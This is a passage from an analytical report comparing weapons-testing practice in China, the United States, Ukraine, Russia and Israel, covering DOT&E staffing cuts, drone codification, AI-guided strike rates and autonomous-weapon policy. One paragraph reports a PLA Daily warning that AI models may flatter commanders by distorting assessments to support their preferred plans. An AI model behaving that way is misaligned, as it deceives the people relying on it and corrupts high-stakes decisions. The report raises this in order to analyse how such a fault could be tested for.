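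Engineers elsewhere in the industry thought more checking was necessary. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), at a Shanghai missile institute, wrote in *利用“三再”方法提升导弹武器装备可靠性的研究与实践* that a single round of design often fails to meet the demands of combat. They recommended analysing, redesigning and verifying each missile again, with tests that push it to extremes. They aimed partly to fix problems that had appeared in use, so some faults had evidently got past earlier tests.

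### Chinese studies of American test reform

Chinese engineers study American testing closely. *Evolution and Enlightenment of the U.S. Military Equipment T&E Theory*, which Yang, He and colleagues presented at a conference in Zhengzhou in December 2022, traces American testing from an artillery board in 1902, through the reforms after the Vietnam War, to the independent Pentagon testing office. Seven of the nine Chinese works it cites are also about American testing.

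They argue that every major change in American testing practice followed a change in the country's strategic situation or military needs. American officials learned from failures in Vietnam that a weapon could meet its specifications and still do badly in combat, and budget cuts after the Cold War led them to combine tests and share ranges.

Yang and colleagues made three recommendations for China. The armed services should plan their test ranges together, because building them separately wastes money and produces equipment that does not work together. Operational testing should be more independent, since the organisations that develop and make Chinese weapons still played a large part in it. Engineers should introduce combat conditions earlier, in developmental testing, which at the time mostly meant checking specifications in a laboratory, so that faults are exposed before they delay a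 programme. Yang and colleagues recommended these conditions only for testing the characteristics that combat affects most, because simulating a battlefield for every test would cost too much.

China had already set up a special department to manage testing by then. The paper makes proposals, however, and does not show how many the PLA adopted. If Chinese operational testing becomes more independent, the influence of an American office may be part of the reason, though Washington has since proposed cutting that office's budget. Other countries can also copy American shortcuts, such as combining developmental and operational tests, which Yang and colleagues report the Pentagon encouraged from 2001 to save time and money.

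### Warnings, ambitions and official positions in 2026

More recent evidence comes mainly from *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. According to The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?*, the newspaper warned in May 2026 that some units did not trust their new weapons or understand how they worked, and that others kept the equipment locked away as "treasured assets". *PLA Daily* did not name the units or estimate how common the problem was.

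One possible explanation is that weapons are reaching units before soldiers can use them, a problem that good operational testing should have revealed. That would support the Western assumption about haste. Another is that officers are afraid of breaking something expensive, which would mean that some Chinese officers are too cautious. The newspaper urged commanders to use the equipment more boldly and to train in harsher conditions.

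A June article in *PLA Daily* was about AI models that tell users what they want to hear. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports that the article called this tendency a "severe threat" to command decisions, because a model might distort its assessment to support a plan the commander already preferred. Conventional accuracy tests could miss this fault if testers asked only neutral questions. To catch it, they would need to repeat each question with different hints about the answer the user wanted.

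*PLA Daily* also insists that commanders must make the final decisions, though a commander can take full responsibility for a weapon that nobody has tested properly. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles for key phrases and found that those asserting a human commander's final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period. Most of the increase therefore came from the newspaper writing more about AI, as the rate rose only from about 4.7 to 6.1 assertions per 100 AI articles. Lim treats the results as a record of the institution's official position, which may differ from what officers privately believe.

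Chinese officials say similar things to foreigners. According to The Truth International's *Beijing raises ethical concerns over battlefield algorithms*, an official named Jiang spoke of "human primacy" and said that weapons with AI should always remain under human control. China told the United Nations in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it described them narrowly. Kania explains that the description covers weapons that nobody can stop once started, that kill indiscriminately and that learn in unexpected ways. The radar-hunting Israeli Harpy would probably fall outside it. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, called Beijing's policy ambiguous.

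Foreigners have had little chance to ask the PLA about its safety practices. A former Pentagon official writes in CSIS's *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI* that the Department of Defense twice asked the Chinese military to discuss reducing AI risks, and that the Chinese side kept the subject off the agenda both times. That could reflect secrecy or distrust of Americans as easily as indifference to safety.

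Other Chinese statements favour speed. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov, 2026) reports that President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI. It also describes a journal article in which Major General Zhu, head of the PLA's Army Engineering University, proposed using AI to automate decisions in real time. That proposal is somewhat at odds with the newspaper's assurances about commanders. In October, PLA Daily's *关注无人精确毁伤作战* (2026) called precision strikes by unmanned weapons an inevitable choice for modern high-end war and cited competition between great powers as a reason.

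Politics may add to the pressure. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of China's most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli. By then, five of the six members Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 had been removed or were under investigation. Lim argues that Xi's purges and the enthusiasm for AI both come from distrust of the army's commanders. Nouwens (*AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, 2025) similarly suggests that, if corruption persists among senior officers, leaders might turn to AI command systems to get around disloyal ones. Leaders would then have a reason unrelated to engineering culture to accept immature technology, and there would be fewer experienced generals to object.

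Corruption could also defeat a well-designed test. Suppose 10 of the 50 missiles in a batch are duds and the other 40 always hit. If the PLA picks 15 at random and allows up to two misses, the batch passes 36% of the time. If a bribed inspector lets the manufacturer choose the 15, the batch can pass every time. There is little direct public evidence of how corruption has affected the quality of Chinese weapons, so it is unclear how often anything like this happens.

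The PLA does not appear to have published a test standard for autonomous weapons, although it may well have an internal one. More public information is available about new test ranges. *一片试验海，何以成为高端海工装备“摇篮”* (Zhang and Li, 2026), a Xinhua report on the PLA's news site, describes a national range at Weihai, on the Yellow Sea, with 90 square kilometres of water for trials. The range has hosted more than 100 major trials and helped to develop over 50 types of marine equipment. The uses described in the report are civilian, but underwater robots that clean hulls need much the same kind of trials as those that hunt submarines.

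One company at Weihai makes robots that scrub the hulls of cargo ships. Its engineers can reach water 70 metres deep within 20 minutes, and when they find a fault they can return to shore to fix it. Access to the range cut their development time by more than half.

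## The American procurement record

The United States publishes far more about its weapons programmes than China does, so outsiders can follow its testing from year to year. Between May 2025 and late 2026, American leaders cut the office that oversees operational tests, rewrote the rules for buying weapons and planned a new command for autonomous ones. National attitudes to risk are unlikely to have changed much in that time, so this record helps separate culture from other causes.

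### Why Congress created an independent testing office

Before 1983, a general who had spent years promoting a weapon could also command the officers who tested it. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, two Democratic critics of the Pentagon, wrote in a letter that the results of this arrangement persuaded the Senate to vote 91 to 5 for an independent testing office (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They cite the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed tests. An earlier statement from Warren's office (2022) also cites rigged tests and falsified reports.

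The armed services still run the operational tests. The Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E) approves the test plans for major programmes, monitors the trials and sends its own evaluation to the secretary of defense and Congress. It judges whether troops can do their job with the weapon (effectiveness) and whether the weapon is reliable and practical enough to keep in use (suitability). Congress put the office in charge of live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). In live-fire tests, crews shoot at real equipment to learn whether it would survive combat.

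*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a wide review of test practice by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine". GAO attributes delays to unrealistic plans rather than to testing, which programme managers often blame. These plans include optimistic guesses about how the weapon will do in its tests. When the tests reveal faults years later, costs rise, schedules slip and officials settle for less capable weapons.

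In June 2025, 79 major programmes expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years for 82 programmes in May 2019. Between those dates, the Pentagon had rewritten its procurement rules to emphasise speed. The comparison may be unfair to the new rules, because they also offered quicker routes, and the fastest programmes may have taken those and dropped out of GAO's average.

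Even if the final operational trials took a full year, abolishing them would shorten a 12-year programme by only 8%. Fixing the faults they find takes longer, but those faults would exist without the trials.

### The cuts to the testing office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut most of its staff. He wrote that it performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that the order reduced authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, removed all but one senior executive and ended contractor support within seven days. The number of posts had risen to 45 by September 2025.

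GAO's June 2026 report on the reorganisation, *Weapon Systems Testing*, breaks the posts down by area. The totals in the last row are sums of its figures.

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
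| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May column adds up to 89, not 126, so the initial cut was either 66% or 76%, depending on which total is used. Space and strategic warfare later regained six of the eleven posts it had lost, while land warfare, previously the largest area, regained one of fifteen.

The office also oversaw fewer programmes. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes from 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO found that several factors contributed, so the loss of staff may not explain all of the drop. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, reports that the Army's new XM7 infantry rifle was among the weapons that came off the list. The group points out that the XM7, like the M16, introduced a new type of ammunition.

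Shortening the list made the remaining work more manageable. Excluding the front office, there were about 3.7 programmes per post before the cuts. In June 2025, with the old list still in force, there were more than 11. By January 2026 there were 4.6, about a quarter more than before the cuts. Not everyone in these posts oversaw individual weapons. The averages also don't reflect the loss of expertise, as staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in fields they did not know well. For about two months, they also lost access to test data kept by IDA, the research centre that supported the office.

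These staff members warned that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They were hardly neutral, since most of their colleagues had lost their jobs, but few people were better placed to know which test plans were going unread.

A shortage of money cannot explain the cuts. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, which is 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon later requested for 2027. Warren and Norcross put the budget cut at nearly 80% in the 2025 reorganisation, while the Arms Control Association put it at two-thirds in a later administration proposal. Congress resisted by requiring the secretary, in its defence act for fiscal 2026, to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. A House-Senate spending agreement also provided $336 million for Pentagon test activities, about $18 million more than the White House requested, according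 to a news report on ArcaMax.

Another letter from Senator Warren's office gives a less flattering explanation. It cites press reports that the cuts were retaliation against the testing office for putting Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, on its oversight list. This evidence is second-hand, but if the reports are right, a dispute over one programme weakened the oversight of many others, and national culture and foreign rivalry had little to do with it.

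### The removal of public test reports

On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. Readers now need a Defense Department access card to read them, although the law requires the department to publish the reports online. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble a detailed profile of American weaknesses from the reports.

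That danger is plausible, because an analyst can combine facts that are harmless separately, and AI makes this much easier. But it is a better reason to withhold future reports than to hide old ones, because anyone could download the old ones for years and the watchdog group has put copies back online.

Earlier administrations restricted the reports too. Officials took them down for a time after the attacks of September 2001 but gave journalists paper copies, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. Warren complained about limits on the annual report in 2022, under a Democratic president. American openness about test results has therefore varied within one generation, under both parties.

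### Fast-track programmes

The office is weakest at covering the "middle tier of acquisition", a route that lets the services skip many of the usual steps to produce a prototype or field a weapon within about five years. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, or 14%. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to widen this coverage, so lawmakers evidently thought it too thin even before the cuts.

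Staff told GAO that the services might use the fast track to avoid operational and live-fire tests. They were describing what the services could do, and a service can choose the fast track simply because it wants a weapon soon. The services may also have tested the other 95 or so efforts thoroughly themselves. But without the office's review, Congress has to rely on the services' own account of the results, as it did before 1983.

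Directive 3000.09 requires realistic operational testing of autonomous weapons on every procurement route, but it is an internal policy. The legal requirement for the Pentagon's testing office to approve test plans covers major programmes. GAO has suggested that Congress consider whether fast-track programmes need an explicit oversight requirement. Until they have one, independent review of a fast-track drone depends largely on whether the office's small staff has time for it.

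### The official case for speed

Hegseth explained the new approach at the National War College on 7 November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." According to Rev's transcript, *Hegseth at National War College*, he said that a weapon that was 85% of what troops wanted, delivered now, was far better than a perfect one that never finished its tests. The Pentagon would buy the incomplete version and improve it in stages. He said testing "early and often" was essential at certain points, but testing for its own sake delayed delivery.

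The phrase "85% solution" can mean two different things. A drone that flies 17 kilometres instead of the 20 in its specification meets 85% of the requirement, and a commander can plan around the shortfall. A drone that works in 85% of missions and fails unpredictably in the rest is harder to use. Without operational tests, the commander may not know which kind of drone the unit has received.

Hegseth also blamed delays on paperwork unrelated to testing. The department often took more than 300 days to validate a requirements document, before engineers had built anything to test. He abolished that process in the same speech. The reform could save most of a year on some programmes without cutting any trials.

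The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, went further in the artificial intelligence strategy it issued on 9 January. In it, Hegseth called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI may not do what its users intend. The strategy requires officials to remove "blockers" in several areas, including testing and certification. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

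Read literally, that power could extend to the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, although the strategy does not mention the directive. It could not apply to the operational tests the law requires for major programmes. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treated barriers in testing as "operational risks", implying that the time a test takes endangers troops.

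The strategy also calls for the military to have new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. Many of these models will do office work or help with planning, and the deadline is not a schedule for fielding weapons. If developers applied it to targeting software, testers would have to run about 100 trials a day for 30 days, then start again with the next version. By the rule of three, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000. They could run that many in 30 days in a simulator, but not with live fire.

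Hegseth justified the hurry by saying that rivals were developing and delivering weapons at a "sobering" rate. He did not claim in the speech that they tested less. American officials may therefore cut tests in response to a rival's output, however careful its engineers are. The AI strategy also asserts that the United States leads in military AI and must extend its lead. The United States was thus hurrying while claiming to be ahead, and Chinese engineers were writing that they trailed the Americans, although hurrying is usually thought to appeal most to the country that is behind.

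### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and other robotic weapons across the armed forces. It would have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). That phrase normally means powers to buy equipment and train people. Each service would also set up a component for autonomous warfare (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

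Hegseth said Ukraine showed the need for a system built to adapt, whatever type of drone it used. The command would join procurement to operations, so that soldiers, engineers and companies could change a weapon quickly as they learned from using it. A team called Project Agincourt, led by Owen West, a former Goldman Sachs trader and Marine, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL, has a year to prepare for the command.

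West and Strasiser set the timetable in a memo of 30 November. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department was to consult Congress about the command's buying powers by the end of December and send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027. It needs legislation, but West and Strasiser wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

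Joining buyers and users could improve testing. A drone crew that finds a fault in the morning could speak to the engineer that afternoon, whereas a traditional programme might log the fault for the next annual upgrade. But combining the two roles would also put the people responsible for fast delivery in charge of much of the evidence on whether the weapons work. One version of the defence bill would have made the commander the main operational test authority for these weapons, weakening the separation that Congress created in 1983. A possible remedy is to let the command run its own trials but have it send the raw data to outside testers.

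### The arguments for and against fielding sooner

Delay can also kill soldiers, and supporters of reform are right that casualties caused by a missing weapon seldom appear in test reports. Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn make a broader case for reform in *Time to Accept Risk in Defense Acquisitions*. They argue that when the United States had an unchallenged technological lead, its main procurement risks were overspending and buying faster than the services could absorb, but that the greatest risk now is falling behind, particularly to China. They add that many weapons that passed through the old system still had errors.

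The argument is strongest for small, cheap weapons that the army will soon replace. A two-year test is useless for a drone that will be obsolete in one year. Sending more drones can also compensate for unreliability. If each drone hits its target 70% of the time and they fail independently, three sent at the same target have a 97% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.3³). But if the enemy finds a jamming signal that defeats their shared software, all three will probably miss.

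Using more drones also makes it more likely that at least one will attack something it should not. If each drone independently has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance for a group of three is 5.9%. An army that can tolerate many misses may still need long tests to show that its drones rarely attack civilians or its own troops.

Critics of the cuts worry more about unknown defects than known ones. Troops can often work around a documented fault, and Congress can withhold money until the manufacturer fixes it. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending, told Military Times that lawmakers would have much less information for such decisions. Murphy also expected the cuts to cost more than they saved. That is plausible if a fault discovered late means rebuilding thousands of weapons, but it depends on how many costly faults the office catches that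 the services would have missed.

The two sides could agree on the following rule and still disagree about the numbers to put into it. Suppose that skipping the last trials delivers a weapon m months sooner. In war it saves L lives a month if it works. With probability q it has a serious fault that the trials would have caught, and in that case it saves nobody and costs F lives before troops discover the problem. Skipping the trials saves lives on average if

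(1 − q)Lm > qF

If q is 20%, L is 5 and m is 12, skipping the trials is worthwhile if a fault would kill fewer than 240 people. If the trials take only two months, the limit falls to 40. Supporters of speed generally assume a large m, but GAO's account of the causes of delay suggests that m is often smaller than they think. Close monitoring reduces F, but a flaw shared by every copy of the weapon can make F very large. In peacetime, the gain from skipping the trials is close to zero unless a war starts during the months saved, although soldiers may also find the fault in an exercise before it kills anyone.

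Dumbacher, Horowitz and Kahn supported the reforms but warned that they would fail if they undermined the tests of whether new weapons work. Their measures of success include fewer cost overruns, quicker cancellation of bad programmes and faster delivery of cheap missiles and drones in large numbers. Only results from military units would show whether the weapons that arrived sooner also worked.

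### What would settle the argument

The most useful single figure would be the share of serious faults troops find in a weapon's first two years that testers had already recorded. If troops report 30 such faults and the test reports had listed 24 of them, the share is 80%. A fall to 40% after the cuts would support the critics, and an unchanged share would support Hegseth. Counting only the faults in test reports would mislead, because a smaller office will record fewer faults even if the weapons are getting worse.

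The sudden shortening of the oversight list lets researchers compare the weapons that lost independent oversight with those that kept it. But officials may have dropped the safest programmes first, and the numbers are small. If the true rates of serious undocumented faults were 20% among the 92 dropped programmes and 10% among the 173 that remained, a standard statistical test would detect the difference only a little more than half the time. Researchers would have to compare similar weapons and follow them for years.

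The department would also need to record how each programme spends its time, because "delayed by testing" can mean that a test range was busy, that the trials themselves were slow, or that the weapon did not work. More ranges would solve the first problem and better simulators might help with the second, but cutting oversight would not fix the third.

Programmes can also go faster without removing testers. In its 2025 review, GAO compared the Pentagon's rules with the practice of leading companies, which involve testers from the start, test in short cycles, use detailed digital models and ask users for feedback throughout. The rules for urgent purchases and software reflected some of these practices, but those for major programmes and the fast track, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. GAO made 13 recommendations, of which the department accepted seven fully and five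 in part. It had carried out none of them by August 2026, according to Warren and Norcross.

The testing office wants similar changes. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for "more extreme measures" to break down the separation between contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests. The office wants to use data from every stage, including from early versions that soldiers already have, and to build diagnostics into software so that faults appear sooner. Its acting director served under Hegseth and had reason to sound enthusiastic, but the office says it had urged such changes for several years. Testers would have to work with each weapon's designers long before there is anything to fire, which would be difficult for an office with 45 posts and 173 programmes.

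### What a reversal within two years implies about culture

By the end of 2026 the US defence secretary had cut the independent testers, promised to accept more acquisition risk and told officials to treat test requirements as possible obstacles. In early 2025 an observer could have attributed the country's lengthy weapons testing to a love of procedure and a fear of failure. The policy changed because an election put different people in charge, with the authority to change the rules, not because Americans had become bolder.

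In the November 2025 speech, Hegseth attributed the Pentagon's caution to both institutions and culture. He said that a slow process had produced a risk-averse culture, that people adapted to this culture in order to succeed, and that the process and the culture then reinforced each other. This is a claim about one organisation's engineering culture and office habits rather than about Americans in general. It also implies that leaders can change the culture by changing what they reward, and Hegseth tried to do this by grading programmes mainly on how quickly weapons reach troops.

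Impatience with procedure was also old. Hegseth opened with a passage taken almost word for word from Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's 10 September 2001 speech attacking the Pentagon bureaucracy. American officials have wanted both speed and careful oversight for decades. A defender of the cultural view could attribute both impulses to the national culture, but could not then use culture to predict which one will prevail in a given year.

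Culture may still affect how far the change goes. The cuts reduced oversight, but nobody has published figures showing how much the services' own testing fell as a result. Test engineers at an Army range may keep running the trials they consider necessary, even if nobody in Washington reads the results. If they did so for several years, that would be good evidence of a durable engineering culture.

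A foreign government that assumed American caution was fixed would have misjudged the United States within two years. Chinese planners deciding how much to test their own weapons would learn more from the Pentagon's current rules, staffing and budgets than from a ranking of national attitudes to risk. The removal of the test reports has made even this kind of assessment harder.

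## Fielding and failures in Ukraine, Russia, Israel and the United States

Ukraine and Russia have fielded partly autonomous drones on a larger scale than any peacetime army. Both inherited the Soviet weapons industry, so it is useful to compare their practices, and also to compare Ukraine's practices before and after the invasion of February 2022. The cases from Israel and the United States are older, and the engineers had much more time.

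The amount that the machine decides varies a great deal between these weapons.

| Weapon | What the machine does | Who picks the target | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian attack drones with AI guidance | Steers the final approach | Usually the operator | Interviews with officers and manufacturers |
| Hornet, a mid-range attack drone used by Ukraine | Detects, tracks and attacks | Unclear | An unnamed defence source and a reference book |
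| Russian swarm drone, 2025 | Finds, classifies and attacks | Reportedly the software | A Ukrainian electronic warfare expert |
| Uran-9, a Russian ground robot | Very little | A remote operator | A Russian defence ministry researcher |
| Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar drone | Searches and attacks | The software | The manufacturer and trade press |
| Harop, a later Israeli drone with a camera | Flies and homes in | An operator, except in anti-radar mode | The manufacturer and trade press |
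| Patriot missile system in automatic mode | Classifies and fires | The software, unless the crew stops it | Official inquiries |
| American drone boats in trials | Steers | Nobody, since the trials tested navigation | Leaked videos and unnamed officials |

Only the Harpy, the Patriot's automatic mode and, if the reports are right, the Russian swarm drone clearly meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. The other systems are still relevant because armies are mostly adding autonomy one function at a time.

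### How Ukraine approves a drone

Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency can buy a drone only after the defence ministry has codified it, which means entering it in the supply catalogue under a NATO stock number. The agency's 2025 guide, *How a drone manufacturer supplies their product to the Ukrainian Armed Forces*, sets out the steps. The manufacturer shows the drone to a military unit, and the two test it together. If the unit wants the drone, it sends a formal request to the ministry, whose commission runs more tests and decides. The manufacturer must also submit test reports confirming every specification it claims. Start-ups can also go through Brave1, a government-backed organisation that gives them grants for prototypes and helps with testing.

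Ukraine's Ministry of Defence promises to finish codifying a new drone within 10 days if the paperwork is complete, according to its *Codification of new models of unmanned aerial systems (UAS)*. Those 10 days cover only the last step, and a manufacturer may have spent months on prototypes and trials before applying.

The government relaxed the rules further on 2 March 2026, according to World Law Group's *Ukraine Simplifies the Codification of Military Products* (2026). Manufacturers now approve their own technical specifications, and the Ministry of Defence can codify a product before the armed forces confirm that they need it. When the state buys drones, a quality certificate from the manufacturer is enough. The ministry's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification* states that the manufacturer takes full responsibility for quality. Ukrainian law does not define autonomous weapons,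 so a drone that chose its own targets would apparently need no extra approval.

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence codified 1,526 models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, up from 983 a year earlier, according to its *Deep strike, middle strike, electronic warfare* (2026). At more than six models a day, testing each one 30 times would have required almost 46,000 trials, and 30 trials are too few to show that a weapon is reliable. Much of the real testing must therefore happen after the army has bought the weapon.

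Military units do some of the testing as customers of DOT-Chain Defence, an online marketplace where they spend an allotted budget on the drones they choose and leave ratings and comments for the manufacturers. The ministry planned to buy 70% of its drones this way in 2026, with delivery in as little as two weeks, according to Censor.NET's *70% of UAV procurement in 2026 to go through DOT-Chain Defence*. Units should soon stop buying a drone that doesn't start or keeps missing, but a crew may never learn that its drone destroyed the wrong lorry 50 kilometres behind the front.

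Foreign firms can also test their weapons on Ukraine's front line. Under Brave1's "Test in Ukraine" scheme, which began in July 2025, a company sends its weapon, trains Ukrainian troops online and waits for their reports, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025). About 45 firms had applied by August, with products including drones, lasers, missiles and AI systems (Defense Mirror's *Some 45 Foreign Firms Apply To Test Weapons in Ukraine*, 2025).

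Skydio, an American drone company, designed its X2 reconnaissance drone around American military requirements from the early 2010s, when US troops in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers in Ukraine cut its connection. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. More trials against the original requirements would not have exposed the problem, because the military had written them for enemies who did little jamming.

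### How well AI guidance works

Usually, an operator flies the drone towards a target and selects it on a screen. The software stores an image of the target and steers the drone towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link.

CSIS reports that this kind of guidance raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80% and cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. The two claims are roughly consistent, since dividing one by the success rate gives an average of 5 to 10 drones per successful strike at the lower rates and about 1.3 at the higher ones. But CSIS's figures come from interviews with officers and manufacturers, and nobody has published a trial comparing similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software.

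The gain probably also depends on how much the enemy jams. Suppose a drone hits 75% of the time if its link holds, jamming breaks the link on 80% of flights, and an ordinary drone always misses when it loses the link. Ordinary drones would succeed 15% of the time (0.2 × 0.75). Drones that need no link on the final approach would succeed 75% of the time, even though their software aims no better than a human pilot. On a test range without jamming, the same software would show no benefit. If the Russians switched from jamming to decoys, the drones' 75% success rate could fall quickly.

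Other accounts from 2025 were less favourable. One Ukrainian manufacturer that had tested drones with AI targeting for almost two years said in May that they worked "mediocrely" near the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). They had trouble following moving targets, and the cameras on small drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away, whereas CSIS had given an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat. Bohdan, a pilot from Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech".

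The type of drone may explain some of this disagreement. The manufacturer said guidance usually worked on long-range fixed-wing drones and that the problems were with small quadcopters. Few soldiers had used the technology by then. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

AI guidance became much more common over the following year. It spread to small attack drones in 2025 and to mid-range ones in 2026, according to Trench Art. Janes (2026), a defence publisher, reported in September that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, most of them with AI guidance. A Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones put the Hornet's success rate above 80%, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. A Russian source has less reason than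 the manufacturer to exaggerate the Hornet's success, though it may do so to make Russian commanders act.

Ukrainian forces also use AI guidance against incoming drones. Varenikova (2026) reported in June that interceptors had made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type attack drones since November. These strikes show that the method can work, but its success rate is unknown without the number of attempts.

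If Ukrainian crews logged every Hornet flight, 10,000 flights would give them the hit rate to within about one percentage point, far more precisely than most peacetime trials could. They would learn much less about mistaken attacks. By the rule of three, 10,000 flights without such a mistake would rule out a rate above 0.03%, but only if someone could recognise each mistake. That would be hard because the explosion destroys the camera and Ukrainian investigators cannot visit a road behind Russian lines.

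### Russia's Uran-9 and its AI-guided drones

The Uran-9 is a small robotic tank with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. Russia tried it in Syria, and in April 2018 A. P. Anisimov, a senior researcher at a defence ministry institute, described the results at a conference in St Petersburg. According to Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank*, operators could control it from only 300–500 metres away among low buildings. The American Foreign Policy Council says the intended range was several kilometres. Operators lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half.

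The robot also had to stop before firing, and its cannon fired late six times and failed completely once. One of its sensors often detected objects that were not there. Anisimov concluded that Russian combat robots could not yet do their jobs in conventional fighting.

Most of these were failures of remote control and machinery, and autonomy was almost absent. *Russia’s Killer UGV “Not Able to Perform the Assigned Tasks”* (Overt Defense, 2019) cites a leaked report by the British firm BAE Systems, which found that the robot could do little once it lost its signal. More autonomy would have kept it moving, but testers would then have had to examine how an armed vehicle behaves on its own for an hour and a half.

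It is unclear how much fighting the robot saw. Russia wanted to export it, so Russian media should have covered its tests heavily, as Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, pointed out in SOFREP's *Russia claims its unmanned drone tank has seen combat in Syria*. Yet outsiders had heard nothing of it in battle. If the trials took place away from the fighting, the results are worse than they look.

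In January 2019, nine months after the conference, the head of the manufacturer said that the military had accepted the Uran-9 and that the first batch was nearly finished (Military Periscope, 2019). The engineers may have fixed the worst faults by then, or the ministry may have accepted the vehicle despite them. Russia was not short of tanks in Syria, so military need does not explain the decision well. Hopes of export sales, or a wish to show that the programme had produced something, seem more likely reasons.

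Russian practice changed once Russia was fighting a large war. In the second half of 2023, Russian forces began using a version of the Lancet-3 attack drone that could lock on to a target's image. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which one of these drones locks on to an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. Another drone, the Tyuvik, went from its first trials in June 2024 to mass production in May 2025.

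That same month, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 swarm drones a day in test groups of two to six. The drones reportedly found and selected targets and did not need an operator's permission to strike. At that rate, Russian engineers would get about 900 to 1,500 combat test flights a month.

Ukraine was also testing autonomous weapons in combat. In late May 2025 a Ukrainian start-up announced the first autonomous missions of the GOGOL-M, a large drone that carries two small attack drones up to 300 kilometres. The company called the missions a trial, but they were also attacks on Russian targets, so nobody had a chance to reject the weapon before it was used against people.

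### Israel's Harpy and Harop

Israel Aerospace Industries introduced the Harpy, which attacks radars, in the 1980s. This task suits a machine because radars emit distinctive signals that engineers can record and play back on a test range. The later Harop has a camera and an operator who controls the attack, according to The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022). It can still home in on radio emissions by itself, according to StrategyPage's *New Israeli UAV Gets First Combat Experience in Caucasus* (2016). The camera lets the Harop attack many more kinds of target, but these are harder to tell apart than radars, and the designers left identifying them to the operator.

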